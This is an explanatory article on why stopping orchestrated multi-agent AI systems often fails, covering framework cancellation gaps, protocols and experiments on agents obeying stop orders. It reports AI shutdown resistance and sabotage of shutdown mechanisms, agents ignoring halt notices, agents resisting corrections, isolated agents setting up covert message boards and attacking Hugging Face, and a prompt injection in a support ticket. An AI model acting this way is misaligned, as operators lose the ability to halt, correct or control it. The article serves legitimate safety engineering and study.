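# Stopping orchestrated multi-agent systems safely

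## How orchestrated agents work and what stopping them can mean

In an orchestrated multi-agent system, one AI agent, the orchestrator, divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, which often work at the same time. Developers use these systems for research, programming and controlling devices. The agents may run in separate programs and on separate machines, so a control that stops one agent can leave the others running. Anyone who wants to stop the whole system has to know which parts each control stops.

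*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) describes a case from July 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared package repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had set up another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

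AI safety researchers who work on interruptibility study whether an agent has an incentive to avoid interruption. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) separates this from the more mechanical question of whether the software around an agent halts the agent's effects once a person steps in. The mechanical question arises even when no agent resists.

### Model, harness and tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which Joshi (2026) describes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* as a program that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. The model requests an action through a tool call, a structured request that names one of the available tools and supplies its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits this request and other code runs the operation.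 Joshi uses "step" for one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it, and "turn" for everything from the message that starts the work until the harness gives control back.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) found no single definition of "harness" in the literature. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that then runs it. The paper drops this distinction because a running system keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents.

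The harness contains the controls for stopping. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the conditions under which execution may stop among the things a harness determines. Roman and Roman (2026) describe a simple example in *Orchestral AI*. Their program sends the user's message to the model, runs any tool calls the model requests, returns the results, and repeats until the model requests no more tools or the loop reaches its limit. A person can interrupt the program by setting a flag, which takes effect only when the program next checks it while working through the tool calls.

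### Orchestrators and sub-agents

An orchestrator can be a model or ordinary code. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent delegates to specialised sub-agents that run in parallel. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a desktop assistant in which a model writes a plan and a Python program hands each step to a small agent, with at most eight agents running at once. The program finishes with a record of which steps completed, which one failed and which remain. Roman and Roman use "orchestrator" for a single agent that runs its own tool calls, so a stop feature described in a product's documentation may stop something much smaller than an operator expects.

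An orchestrator also holds less information about its sub-agents than its name suggests. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that sub-agents should keep their file reading and failed attempts in their own contexts (the text a model has in front of it) and send back only what the orchestrator still needs. Garg describes a programming session in which four sub-agents were launched at once. Three had finished and the fourth was still running. When the orchestrator checked on them, its tool twice pulled in a full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. The orchestrator's context would therefore be a poor place for an operator in a hurry to look for a list of actions under way.

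### A hypothetical refund run

In a hypothetical example, a shop owes 600 customers a refund of £10 each. The orchestrator handling the job mistakenly puts £100 in every assignment. It has five sub-agents. Three refund agents send refunds to an outside payment provider, an email agent writes to customers who have had their refund, and a stock agent manages inventory and reads no refund data. The refund agents do exactly what their assignments specify, but the amount was already wrong when it reached them.

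Each refund agent keeps four calls to the provider open, for 12 open calls in all. A call takes about 4 seconds, so 12 ÷ 4 = 3 refunds complete per second. The operator notices after about 80 seconds, when the 600 refunds stand as follows.

| Position of the refund | Number | Value at £100 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed by the payment provider | 240 | £24,000 |
| With the provider, no reply yet | 12 | £1,200 |
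| Waiting in a durable queue | 90 | £9,000 |
| Not yet dispatched | 258 | £25,800 |

A durable queue survives a crash. The shop has already overpaid £21,600 on the confirmed refunds alone. Each second adds three more refunds and £270 of overpayment, and if nobody acts, the whole list will be processed in about two minutes.

### The path of one refund

One refund travels like this:

orchestrator → durable queue → refund agent → payment provider → **commit point** → reply to the refund agent → result to the orchestrator

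The orchestrator's model first emits a tool call containing an assignment, such as "refund this customer £100", and the harness places the assignment in a queue. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, a supervising program on each machine, called the site daemon, does this. It checks the agent's permission, logs the event and queues the assignment in a single transaction, so either all of it happens or none of it does. The assignment then stays in the queue whatever happens to the orchestrator.

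A refund agent takes the assignment from the queue. Its model emits a second tool call, this one to the payment provider, and the harness sends it. The refund is now an in-flight action, meaning that the agent has dispatched it but does not yet have the final outcome. Some services hold the connection open until they have a result, while others immediately return a receipt. For example, under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (a widely used interface between agents and tools), a server may answer a call with a task number, and the caller then checks periodically whether the result is ready.

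The refund payment is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent system. Its commit point is the moment the provider accepts the refund for good, after which the caller can no longer withdraw the payment on its own. A request withdrawn before that point costs the shop nothing. Afterwards, the shop needs the provider or the customer to cooperate to get its money back.

The caller usually cannot see where the commit point falls. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that an operation that looks like one act to the caller may be a workflow of unknown depth for its provider. Suppose the refund agents sent the 12 open refunds at even intervals over the last 4 seconds. If the provider commits a refund one second after the call begins, about nine are past the commit point. If it commits after three and a half seconds, only one or two are, but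 the operator sees 12 unanswered calls in both cases.

Trofimov and Novikov therefore distinguish the attempt, the effect it may have had, and what the caller has observed, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" describes only the caller's records, because at any given moment each of the 12 refunds has either happened or not.

The provider's reply goes to the refund agent's harness and then into its model's context, and the agent returns a result to the orchestrator. Errors can enter here too. Sinha concedes that an agent in AnovaX does not check whether its action had the intended effect, so it may finish without raising an error when the action did not work. AnovaX's record of completed, failed and remaining steps also has no entry for actions that were sent but not confirmed, like the 12 refunds.

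### Five things people call stopping

An operator who says they stopped an agent may only have told it to stop. A typed instruction reaches the model with a later request. Joshi describes some harnesses that add such a message to the running turn at the next step and others that hold it until the next turn. A Stop button acts directly on the harness. Under Joshi's rule, once the harness accepts a stop, it starts no tools and sends the model no new requests. To follow this rule, the harness must check for a stop before every tool start and every request, because a tool can still start after the stop if the harness checks only once per step. Neither the message nor the button cancels calls the agent has already sent. The stop may also reach only one agent. Garg found that sub-agents did not inherit the skills (files of working instructions) active in the parent session unless the orchestrator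 passed them along, and the orchestrator would probably need to pass along a typed "stop" too.

Cancelling a task targets a piece of assigned work, and its effect depends heavily on whether an agent has started that work. In *CancelTask*, part of the documentation for the defence company Anduril's task manager, a task ends immediately if no agent has received it. Otherwise, the request goes to the agent that has the task, which may reject the request with an explanation. Under *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still end as completed. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling an agent's task, only leads the caller to expect no more updates about the task and does not specify what happens to the task's effects.

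Cancellation also varies in scope. With *Agentao* (2026), a harness for agents inside other software, a user can cancel a whole turn, one tool call or a sub-agent's background task, and the harness forwards the cancellation only to tools that support it. A report of cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In all three runs on Joshi's own harness, a command kept running and finished its side effect after the harness had reported it as aborted.

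Ending a process is blunter, because the operating system stops the running program without needing its cooperation. Builders often combine this with cancellation. For example, the orchestrator in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) can kill the process of a subtask that has gone astray, free its slot and mark the task as cancelled, so that later tasks can proceed without it. Programs that the process started may keep running unless the operator ends the whole group, and the kill cannot reach the payment provider's servers. A label in a log is weaker evidence that an agent has stopped than a dead process is. AnovaX checks its agents twice a second and marks any that exceed their time limit as KILLED, but those agents are threads inside one Python program, and changing a thread's label does not by itself end its work.

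An operator can also leave the agent running but remove its authority to act by withdrawing its credentials, the keys or tokens that make other systems accept its requests. In a smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, an assistant had read a corrupted schedule and was about to send faulty commands to a lamp. Their software revoked the assistant's right to command devices, and no faulty lamp command got through, while the assistant kept replying to users. Many of those replies were still based on the corrupted schedule, which the researchers had chosen to tolerate. Revoking a credential can also affect other systems that share it. If the shop's tills use the same provider key as the refund agents, revoking the key stops refunds at the tills too.

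The last possibility is to refuse effects where they arrive, even if the agents keep running and sending requests. A check that refuses everything sent under a stopped run is called a fence. Zhan and colleagues place theirs in a gateway that every registered effect must pass through. The gateway checks each effect again at the moment of commitment, under the same lock that a stop command has to take, so one always comes first and no effect can slip through while the stop is taking hold. This protection works without the agent's cooperation, as long as there is no other route to the outside service.

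The five affect the refund run differently when the operator uses each one alone on the orchestrator and all three refund agents. The last row assumes the shop has its own gateway in front of the provider.

| The operator's only action | 12 with the provider | 90 in the queue | 258 not dispatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agents to stop | Carry on | Stay in the queue for whichever agent next reads it | Stay put, if the orchestrator's harness enforces the stop |
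| Cancel their tasks | Stop only if the provider offers cancellation and it arrives in time | Can end at once, since nobody has started them | Have no tasks of their own yet; the orchestrator's task has to go |
| End their processes | Carry on, with no process left to receive the replies | Survive, and go out if a refund agent restarts | Stay put until the orchestrator restarts |
| Withdraw the provider credential | Carry on if the provider has already accepted them | Fail when an agent sends them | Fail when an agent sends them |
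| Refuse refunds at the shop's gateway | Carry on, having already passed the gateway | Fail at the gateway | Fail at the gateway |

None of the five is sure to stop the 12 refunds that are already with the provider. The other 348 will be gone, refused for now, or waiting for an agent to pick them up again, depending on which of the five is used.

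## Why halting the orchestrator leaves dispatched actions running

Suppose the shop's operator kills the orchestrator's process and does nothing else. The orchestrator can no longer dispatch the remaining 258 refunds, which saves the shop £23,220 in overpayments. The 102 refunds already dispatched can still go ahead, because the refund agents keep reading the 90 assignments in the queue and the payment provider keeps processing the 12 calls it has received. At three refunds per second, they complete within about 34 seconds and add 102 × £90 = £9,180 to the overpayment.

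Dispatched actions can keep running after the orchestrator halts even if every part of the system works correctly. The stop signal may have reached only one process, or a queue may have preserved the assignment. The programming language may have no way to interrupt the tool, or an outside service may already have the request. Several of these problems can affect a single refund, so an operator who fixes one may barely reduce the overpayment.

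### Signals and queues

If the orchestrator had started the refund agents as child processes, killing it on Linux or a similar system would leave them running under a new parent. Killing the whole process group would stop them, but the group does not include agents on other machines or agents that a separate service started.

Cancellation can stall in the same way inside an agent framework, the library developers use to build harnesses and orchestrators. For *Stop Means Stop*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan searched the public issue trackers of six frameworks for reports of failed stops. In one report, a LangGraph subgraph (a workflow nested inside another) did not stop on a cancellation error. Elsewhere, users found that cancelling a run did not reach its deepest active agent. Khan counts 13 direct reports of failures of all kinds and treats this as a minimum, partly because an operator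 who never learns of a late effect cannot report it.

Killing the refund agents as well would stop them from reading the durable queue, but perhaps only for a few seconds, because many deployments run a supervisor program that restarts crashed processes. To keep the 90 refunds from going out, the operator has to pause or empty the queue, or have a later step reject them.

### Tools that keep running after a cancellation

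A refund can still go through after the agent handling it has been cancelled. Many harnesses are Python programs that use asyncio, Python's system for interleaving many tasks on one thread. An asyncio task gives up control when it waits at a point marked "await" in the code, and a cancellation takes effect at such a point. Some payment libraries make calls without such points and instead block, occupying their thread until the reply arrives.

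The harness runs a blocking tool on a separate worker thread and awaits the result, so that the tool does not freeze everything else. Cancelling the agent's task interrupts only the wait, and Python has no safe way to end the worker thread from outside. The task ends with a cancellation error while the thread goes on to complete the refund. The refund is then an orphaned action, which is an action that takes effect after the system has reported the cancellation to the caller.

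Khan tested for orphaned actions with small programs that use no language model and contain little besides the control under test. Each program logs every effect as it happens, and Khan set the criterion for failure in advance. On all five Python frameworks in the study, a blocking tool on a worker thread completed its effect after the caller had received the cancellation. Tools written for asyncio stopped cleanly on the three frameworks for which Khan reports results with them. Whether a Stop button works may therefore depend on whether the developer chose a payment library that blocks or one written for asyncio.

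JavaScript has a similar problem even without worker threads. It represents a pending result as a promise and has no command for interrupting one. Developers instead use an AbortSignal, an object that records a request to stop, and the running code has to check it. Khan tested LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, with a tool that contained no blocking code. The framework acknowledged the abort, but the tool's effect still occurred afterwards. The same tool logic had stopped cleanly in Python, so a developer who moves the refund agents to JavaScript could lose working cancellation without changing what the agents do.

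Timeouts produced more varied results. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding Python program. Both reported a timeout, but the tool's action still took effect afterward. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and raised the timeout error only after the tool had finished. An operator who sees that error could easily conclude that the refund failed when it went through. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow its timeout to be set on a blocking tool, so the developer discovers the problem while building the agent.

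| Framework | Effect beside an approval gate | Blocking tool after cancellation | Asyncio or promise-based tool after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Runs during the pause | Finishes | Stops | Lands late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Runs during the pause | Finishes | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs during the pause | Finishes | Stops | Lands late |
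| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs during the pause | Finishes | Stops | No late effect; refuses timeouts on blocking tools |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before an action | Finishes | No result | Lands before the delayed error |
| LangGraph.js | Runs during the pause | Does not apply | Finishes | Lands late |

Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. The tests show that these failures exist and how they happen, but not how often they occur in real deployments. The tests also covered particular releases, and the maintainers may have changed the software since.

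### Approval pauses

An approval gate halts an agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. Suppose the shop had put a gate before each batch of refunds. The orchestrator's model requests two actions in the same turn: starting the £100 refunds, which needs approval, and having the email agent announce them to customers, which doesn't. The operator sees the wrong amount and rejects the refunds, but the emails have already gone out.

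Khan found this behaviour in all five frameworks that have such a gate. These frameworks can run independent branches of a workflow side by side within one step, and the gate suspends only its own branch. The neighbouring branch's effect completes within the same step, before the framework returns control to the program that would pass on a decision, so a faster operator would make no difference. Khan tried five pause lengths on LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, and that effect occurred during the pause in all 20 runs at each length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

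Whether this is a bug depends on what the gate is documented to do. LangGraph's documentation, which Khan quotes, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". An operator could reasonably take this to mean that the whole workflow pauses. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a defect, and claims only that these controls do less than their names imply.

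Khan checked that the result did not depend on hand-built examples by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. Each was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval gate and one to three effects. The other nodes only read data. Whether an effect ran during the pause depended only on its position relative to the gate.

| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---:|
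| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

When a step requests approval, LangGraph finishes that step and then schedules nothing more. Developers can therefore make an action wait for approval by placing it behind the approval gate or in a later step.

### Whether models request such actions together

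The email example depends on the model requesting both actions in one turn. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each offering one consequential tool and two harmless lookups. Among runs in which the model called the consequential tool, GPT-4o also called a lookup in the same turn in 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The behaviour was concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-4o did it in 75% of runs on a clean-up task. On a transfer task, GPT-4o never did it, while Claude did it in 34% of runs.

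Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph on three tasks that tend to trigger the problem, with 300 runs per model. An effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none. An effect occurred during the pause every time a model combined the calls. With GPT-4o, this also happened in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

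The 18% is how often models produced the triggering combination on tasks chosen to provoke it. Khan does not offer it as a rate for ordinary use. Khan's test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential effect on the branch next to it. A product could instead ask for approval inside the consequential tool, so the effect could not happen before approval. Judging by the random workflows, only the harmless lookup would then run during the pause.

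The same paper also provides good evidence that models usually take consequential actions one at a time. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, simulated using a benchmark that other researchers wrote. Of 431 turns with tool calls, about one in seven contained parallel calls, nearly all of them lookups. In the 71 turns that contained an action needing approval, neither model added a lookup.

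Two consequential actions in one turn are more dangerous, since rejecting one may not stop the other. On τ-bench, GPT-4o combined them in 9 of its 52 turns with consequential actions, and Claude never did. Khan also wrote five tasks that each call for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people about it. GPT-4o requested both in a single turn in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential actions. But the 500 runs are weak evidence about newer models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Khan reports no other model's results on the five tasks.

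An orchestrator runs sub-agents in parallel, so their actions can overlap even if each model requests one tool at a time. The shop's three refund agents have 12 calls open between them. If one agent pauses for approval, the other two continue unless the developer built the workflow to make them wait.

An attacker can also cause a model to request an action together with lookups. When Khan planted in a support ticket an instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for Llama, 7 for Claude and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

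### Whether a durable-execution engine solves the problem

The refund agents could run on a durable-execution engine, which records completed steps so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Khan tested Temporal, the engine people name most often, according to the paper. A Temporal workflow performs external actions, such as sending a refund, through units called activities.

When one branch of a Temporal workflow was paused for approval, an activity on a parallel branch still completed its effect while the workflow's status showed that it was awaiting a decision. Khan does not count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation does not say that pausing one branch will hold back the others.

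The only documented way for a running Temporal activity to receive a cancellation is through heartbeats, the progress reports it sends to the server. A blocking activity that sent no heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had received a cancellation error. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and produced no effect. An activity that ran past its deadline also completed its effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late completion.

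A refund call that blocks for four seconds while waiting for the provider sends no heartbeats in that time. Adding heartbeats could stop an activity that has not yet sent its refund, but it would not recall a refund already with the provider. Khan also limited each activity to one attempt so that automatic retries could not affect the results. If a shop leaves retries on, they could also issue refunds after it kills a process. Temporal did prevent completed actions from running again on resume, but this does not stop actions already under way.

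### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

The 12 refunds with the payment provider are outside the shop's systems, so whether the shop can still stop any of them depends on the provider and the protocol that carried the request. Specifications for such protocols distinguish between what a participant "must" do, what it "should" do unless it has good reason not to, and what it "may" do.

A version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released in July 2026 replaced lasting two-way sessions with separate requests and responses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client using HTTP withdraws a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the reply, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. If the client and server communicate through a local program's standard input and output instead, the client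 must send an explicit cancellation notice.

Killing the orchestrator cancels none of the 12 open requests, because their connections belong to the refund agents. If those agents reach the provider over HTTP, killing them does cancel the requests, because the operating system closes their connections.

A server that receives a cancellation should stop processing the request, but it may ignore the cancellation if the request has already finished or is a kind it cannot cancel. Stopping also depends on how the developer wrote the tool. For example, the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK does not forcibly end tool code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking for a cancellation.

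An operator might not expect that cancelling also means losing the replies that show what happened. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. If the operator waits, the 12 replies should arrive within about four seconds. If the operator cancels, some refunds may stop before their commit point, but the shop then has to find out from the provider which ones went through. The overpayment would be at most 12 × £90 = £1,080. A timeout creates the same uncertainty, because the client should then cancel the request and stop waiting. Applications should also show when a user has requested cancellation, and "cancellation requested" would be a more accurate label than "cancelled".

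Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the server may return a task number, which gives the client another way to learn the outcome. Returning the number completes the original request, so closing that request's connection does not cancel the task. The client has to send a separate cancellation with the task number. A killed refund agent cannot do that, and nobody else can either unless the agent saved the number where they can find it.

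Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent assign tasks to another, possibly on a different organisation's servers. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that returns a task to its caller continues processing it in the background. The caller may receive an error if it tries to cancel a task that can't be cancelled, for example because it has already finished.

The caller can safely repeat a cancellation request, since the second has the same effect as the first. However, the repeated request may return "task not found" if the server has deleted the task's record, whether the task was cancelled or completed. An operator who receives this error after trying to cancel a refund cannot tell from it whether the customer has the money.

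A2A also has no command that cancels every task. Zhan and colleagues explain that the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually. If the shop's refund assignments were A2A tasks, refunds would continue at up to three per second while the operator worked through the list. Each cancellation could also fail, since the specification describes it as an attempt for which "success is not guaranteed".

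### How the built-in stop controls compare

Zhan and colleagues compared the controls in seven frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released software. Two of the seven, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, are Microsoft frameworks that Microsoft Agent Framework has succeeded.

| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | What can hold an action before it starts | What happens to work under way |
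|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | Nothing for the operator; the receiving agent may reject a task | The receiver attempts to cancel it, without a guarantee |
| LangGraph | One run or several | An interrupt before or after a node | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | One run or the whole runtime | Approval of code execution, or a handler that drops messages | Async tools and code executors stop; blocking tools and the current message finish |
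| CrewAI | Nothing directly; it has time and iteration limits | A hook before each tool call | Checks and human review come after the action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, now or after its turn | Tool approval and checks on inputs | Async tools stop at their next await; blocking tools continue |
| MCP | One request or task | Confirmation by the user, which is advisory | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
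| Semantic Kernel | One orchestration (experimental) or the whole runtime | A filter on function calls, or a handler that drops messages | Agents that have received messages continue |

Khan also wrote SoundGate, a program that prevents such late effects, and so has a stake in these failures, which makes agreement from a separate team useful. Zhan and colleagues also report that cancellation does not affect blocking tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and they examined a later release (0.24.0) than the one Khan tested (0.17.7). They agree that human review in CrewAI comes after the action.

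According to Zhan and colleagues, the holds in these frameworks all operate inside the agent software, not at the point where the outside effect happens. Most ways of stopping work already under way need the running code to cooperate, but killing a process, such as an AutoGen code executor or an MCP server, does not. If the refund agents reached the provider through an MCP server, killing that server would stop new refund requests by that route, but the provider would still have any requests the server had already forwarded.

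## Choosing between a graceful halt and a forced halt

A forced halt ends an agent's process immediately, so the agent loses any replies it was waiting for and never runs its clean-up code. A graceful halt lets the agent first reach a safe point, where it can stop without leaving something half done, but the agent may do more damage before it gets there. The choice depends on how fast that damage grows, how long the agent takes to reach a safe point, and how harmful it would be not to know what happened to the actions in progress.

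### From an instruction to a kill

The mildest way to stop an agent is a written instruction, which works only if the model responds by requesting no more tools. The harness can instead cancel the run at the next safe point, whatever the model writes. The operator can add a time limit, after which the harness cancels without waiting for a safe point. Killing the process is the most forceful stop.

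Eino, an agent framework for the Go programming language, offers the two middle kinds. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* explains that a cancellation can wait until the model finishes its current reply, wait until all current tool calls finish, or take effect immediately. A developer can also choose to cancel at whichever safe point comes first. Waiting for the tool calls would suit the refund agents, since each could collect the replies to its four open calls and send no more.

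A safe point may never arrive if a tool or a model request hangs, so CloudWeGo advises developers to always set a time limit with these modes. When the limit expires, Eino switches to immediate cancellation. The program that requested the stop can find out whether the agent stopped at a safe point, ran out of time, or finished before the cancellation took effect. The shop needs to know this because if a refund agent ran out of time, its open refunds may or may not have gone through.

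The right time limit for a graceful halt depends on how long the agent's actions take. Refund calls take about 4 seconds and the 12 open ones began at even intervals, so with a 3-second limit, nine replies would arrive and the outcomes of the other three refunds would be unknown. A 5-second limit would normally be long enough for all 12 replies. A 30-second limit would yield no more replies than a 5-second one, and it would give an agent that failed to stop 25 more seconds to send refunds.

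Even Eino's immediate cancellation is probably weaker than killing the process. The sample agent in CloudWeGo's guide has to watch for a cancellation signal, much as JavaScript code does. A payment library that ignored the signal could still produce an orphaned action.

### How far a cancellation spreads

By default, an Eino cancellation affects only the root agent, at the top of the hierarchy. To cancel sub-agents that the root agent calls as tools, developers have to switch on recursive cancellation, which CloudWeGo advises leaving off when in doubt. That default could make a graceful halt very slow. If the shop's orchestrator called its refund agents as tools, a halt "after all current tool calls" would have to wait until those agents had finished everything the orchestrator had given them.

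The scope of a stop can also differ between functions of the same framework. Eino's TurnLoop component is for agents that run continuously and take in new messages. Its graceful and immediate stops both reach nested sub-agents, and a developer can call the graceful one first and the immediate one a few seconds later. But when an urgent message interrupts the current turn, the interruption doesn't automatically reach the sub-agents unless the developer has set a time limit for it. Recursive cancellation covers only nested agents, so it would not reach the shop's refund agents, which take their work from a durable queue.

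*Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming-agent engine with the opposite default. Each session has a single abort controller, and one cancellation from the user goes to the main agent and every active sub-agent. When a user switches to a new session, the engine signals the old task to abort, and the task's clean-up code erases its local state, including the agent's conversation history and task list, before the new session starts. The designers chose this over forcibly killing the task, which might leave stray files or corrupted memory. Erasing the state suits a programmer who has changed their mind, but an operator investigating a wrong refund would want to keep the history and task list.

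Clean-up code can also do more than close files. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) lists cancelling and killing as separate operations in Restate, a durable-execution engine. A cancellation reaches the agent's code as an exception, an error signal that the code can catch to save partial work, free resources or run compensations, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. Killing a process in the ordinary sense stops it before it can do any of this. For the refund run that could be an advantage, because clean-up code that tried to reverse 240 payments would send the provider more requests when the operator wants them to stop.

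Restate can also pause an execution and later resume it from the same place. In the company's example, a developer pauses a document workflow that has a parsing bug, installs a fix and resumes the work. The shop's mistake is in the assignments, not the code, so resumed refund agents would keep sending £100.

### Whether agents obey an instruction to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests how running agents respond to a request to stop. Each agent had the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs and then writing a summary. Its only tool ran read-only commands on the server. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.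 An agent counted as stopped only if it ran no further commands.

The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and neither stopped in any of the 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, which was most of the remaining work. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the command output, but every agent did when it was in the conversation, typically in the summary it wrote after finishing the job.

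Munirathinam then repeated the command-output version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 runs. A further test used a simulated task and six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100.

| Where the notice appeared | Models | Stopped | Mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
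| Conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Tool output, simulated task | Six models | 28 of 120 | No result |

The last row comes from halt notices in tool output, so it doesn't show how often newer models disobey their operators. Attackers plant instructions in tool output, as Khan did with the support ticket that asked for a refund, and developers try to make models ignore them, so a model that ignores a halt notice there may be doing what its developer intended. An operator's typed "stop" is closer to the conversation version, which Munirathinam ran only on the two GPT-4o models. The job was also short and harmless, and Munirathinam concedes that an agent with two read-only commands left may have been wrapping up.

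The same models sometimes behaved very differently when they saw a notice before starting work. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs when the server's login banner told automated agents to leave. Munirathinam concludes that such requests work less well once an agent is under way, but Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs midway and withdrew in only 11 of 20 at login. An operator can't infer how a model will respond at one stage from how it responds at the other, and has to test the model in use at both.

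In the simulated task, Munirathinam also tried a harness that scanned each tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found the halt notice. It stopped all 120 runs. This was certain in advance because the model never got another turn, so the result shows only that the code worked with six models' tool calls. Without the scanner, the agents carried out 195 further actions, about 1.6 per run. However, anyone who can put the notice into a tool's output can use the scanner to stop the agent.

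*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 shutdown trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* proposes imposing the halt on the program around the model, for example by revoking a credential or cutting a connection.

Agents did much better in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates workflows such as dispensing medication or inspecting a site with a drone. Someone gives a clear order to stop or pause before the next operation. Another model, playing a user, then spends up to four turns pressing the agent to carry on. The agent fails if it continues or resumes without permission.

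Judged by Llama-4-Maverick, 12 models failed in an average of 12.3% of episodes, the lowest rate among the study's 16 kinds of failure. Llama-3.3-70B accounts for most of that, having failed in 91.0% of its episodes, while the other 11 models averaged about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 never failed. In each of the four failures examined closely, the agent's first unsafe act came after the second turn, so a person who repeats a request may get past a stop that held at first.

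GPT-4o-mini failed in fewer than one in ten of these episodes, although it never stopped in Munirathinam's tests. The agents' tools may explain part of the difference. Jia and colleagues' simulated agents had tools for checking whether a stop was in force and for holding queued operations, while Munirathinam's agents could only run more commands or write their summary. A developer could give refund agents a similar "hold" tool, but the harness would still need to enforce the stop if a model didn't use it.

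Instructions in the assignment can also make a large difference to whether an agent stops correctly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analytical task when one of its prerequisites has failed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, stopped correctly in 23% of such cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, the rate rose to 79%. But Astra also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. Nobody orders the agent to stop in these tasks, so they measure judgement about when to stop more than obedience.

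### Correcting an agent without stopping it

The shop's operator could leave the agents running and type "refund £10, not £100", but agents seem to handle corrections worse than orders to stop. In Jia and colleagues' tests, with the same judge, agents resisted a correction or applied it too late or incompletely in 84.7% of episodes. Even the three models that never failed to stop mishandled corrections in more than 80%. The judge's labels are imperfect, and human annotators who labelled 160 episodes agreed with each other on only 80% of them. Errors of that size are still unlikely to account for a gap between 12% and 85%.

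In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents working on simulated websites, using models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The interruptions came about 60% of the way through a task and added a requirement, fixed a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the interruption fixed a mistake, Opus reached the corrected goal within about 15 actions in just over half of the tasks. The agents also had to finish the tasks, so some failures reflect how hard the tasks were.

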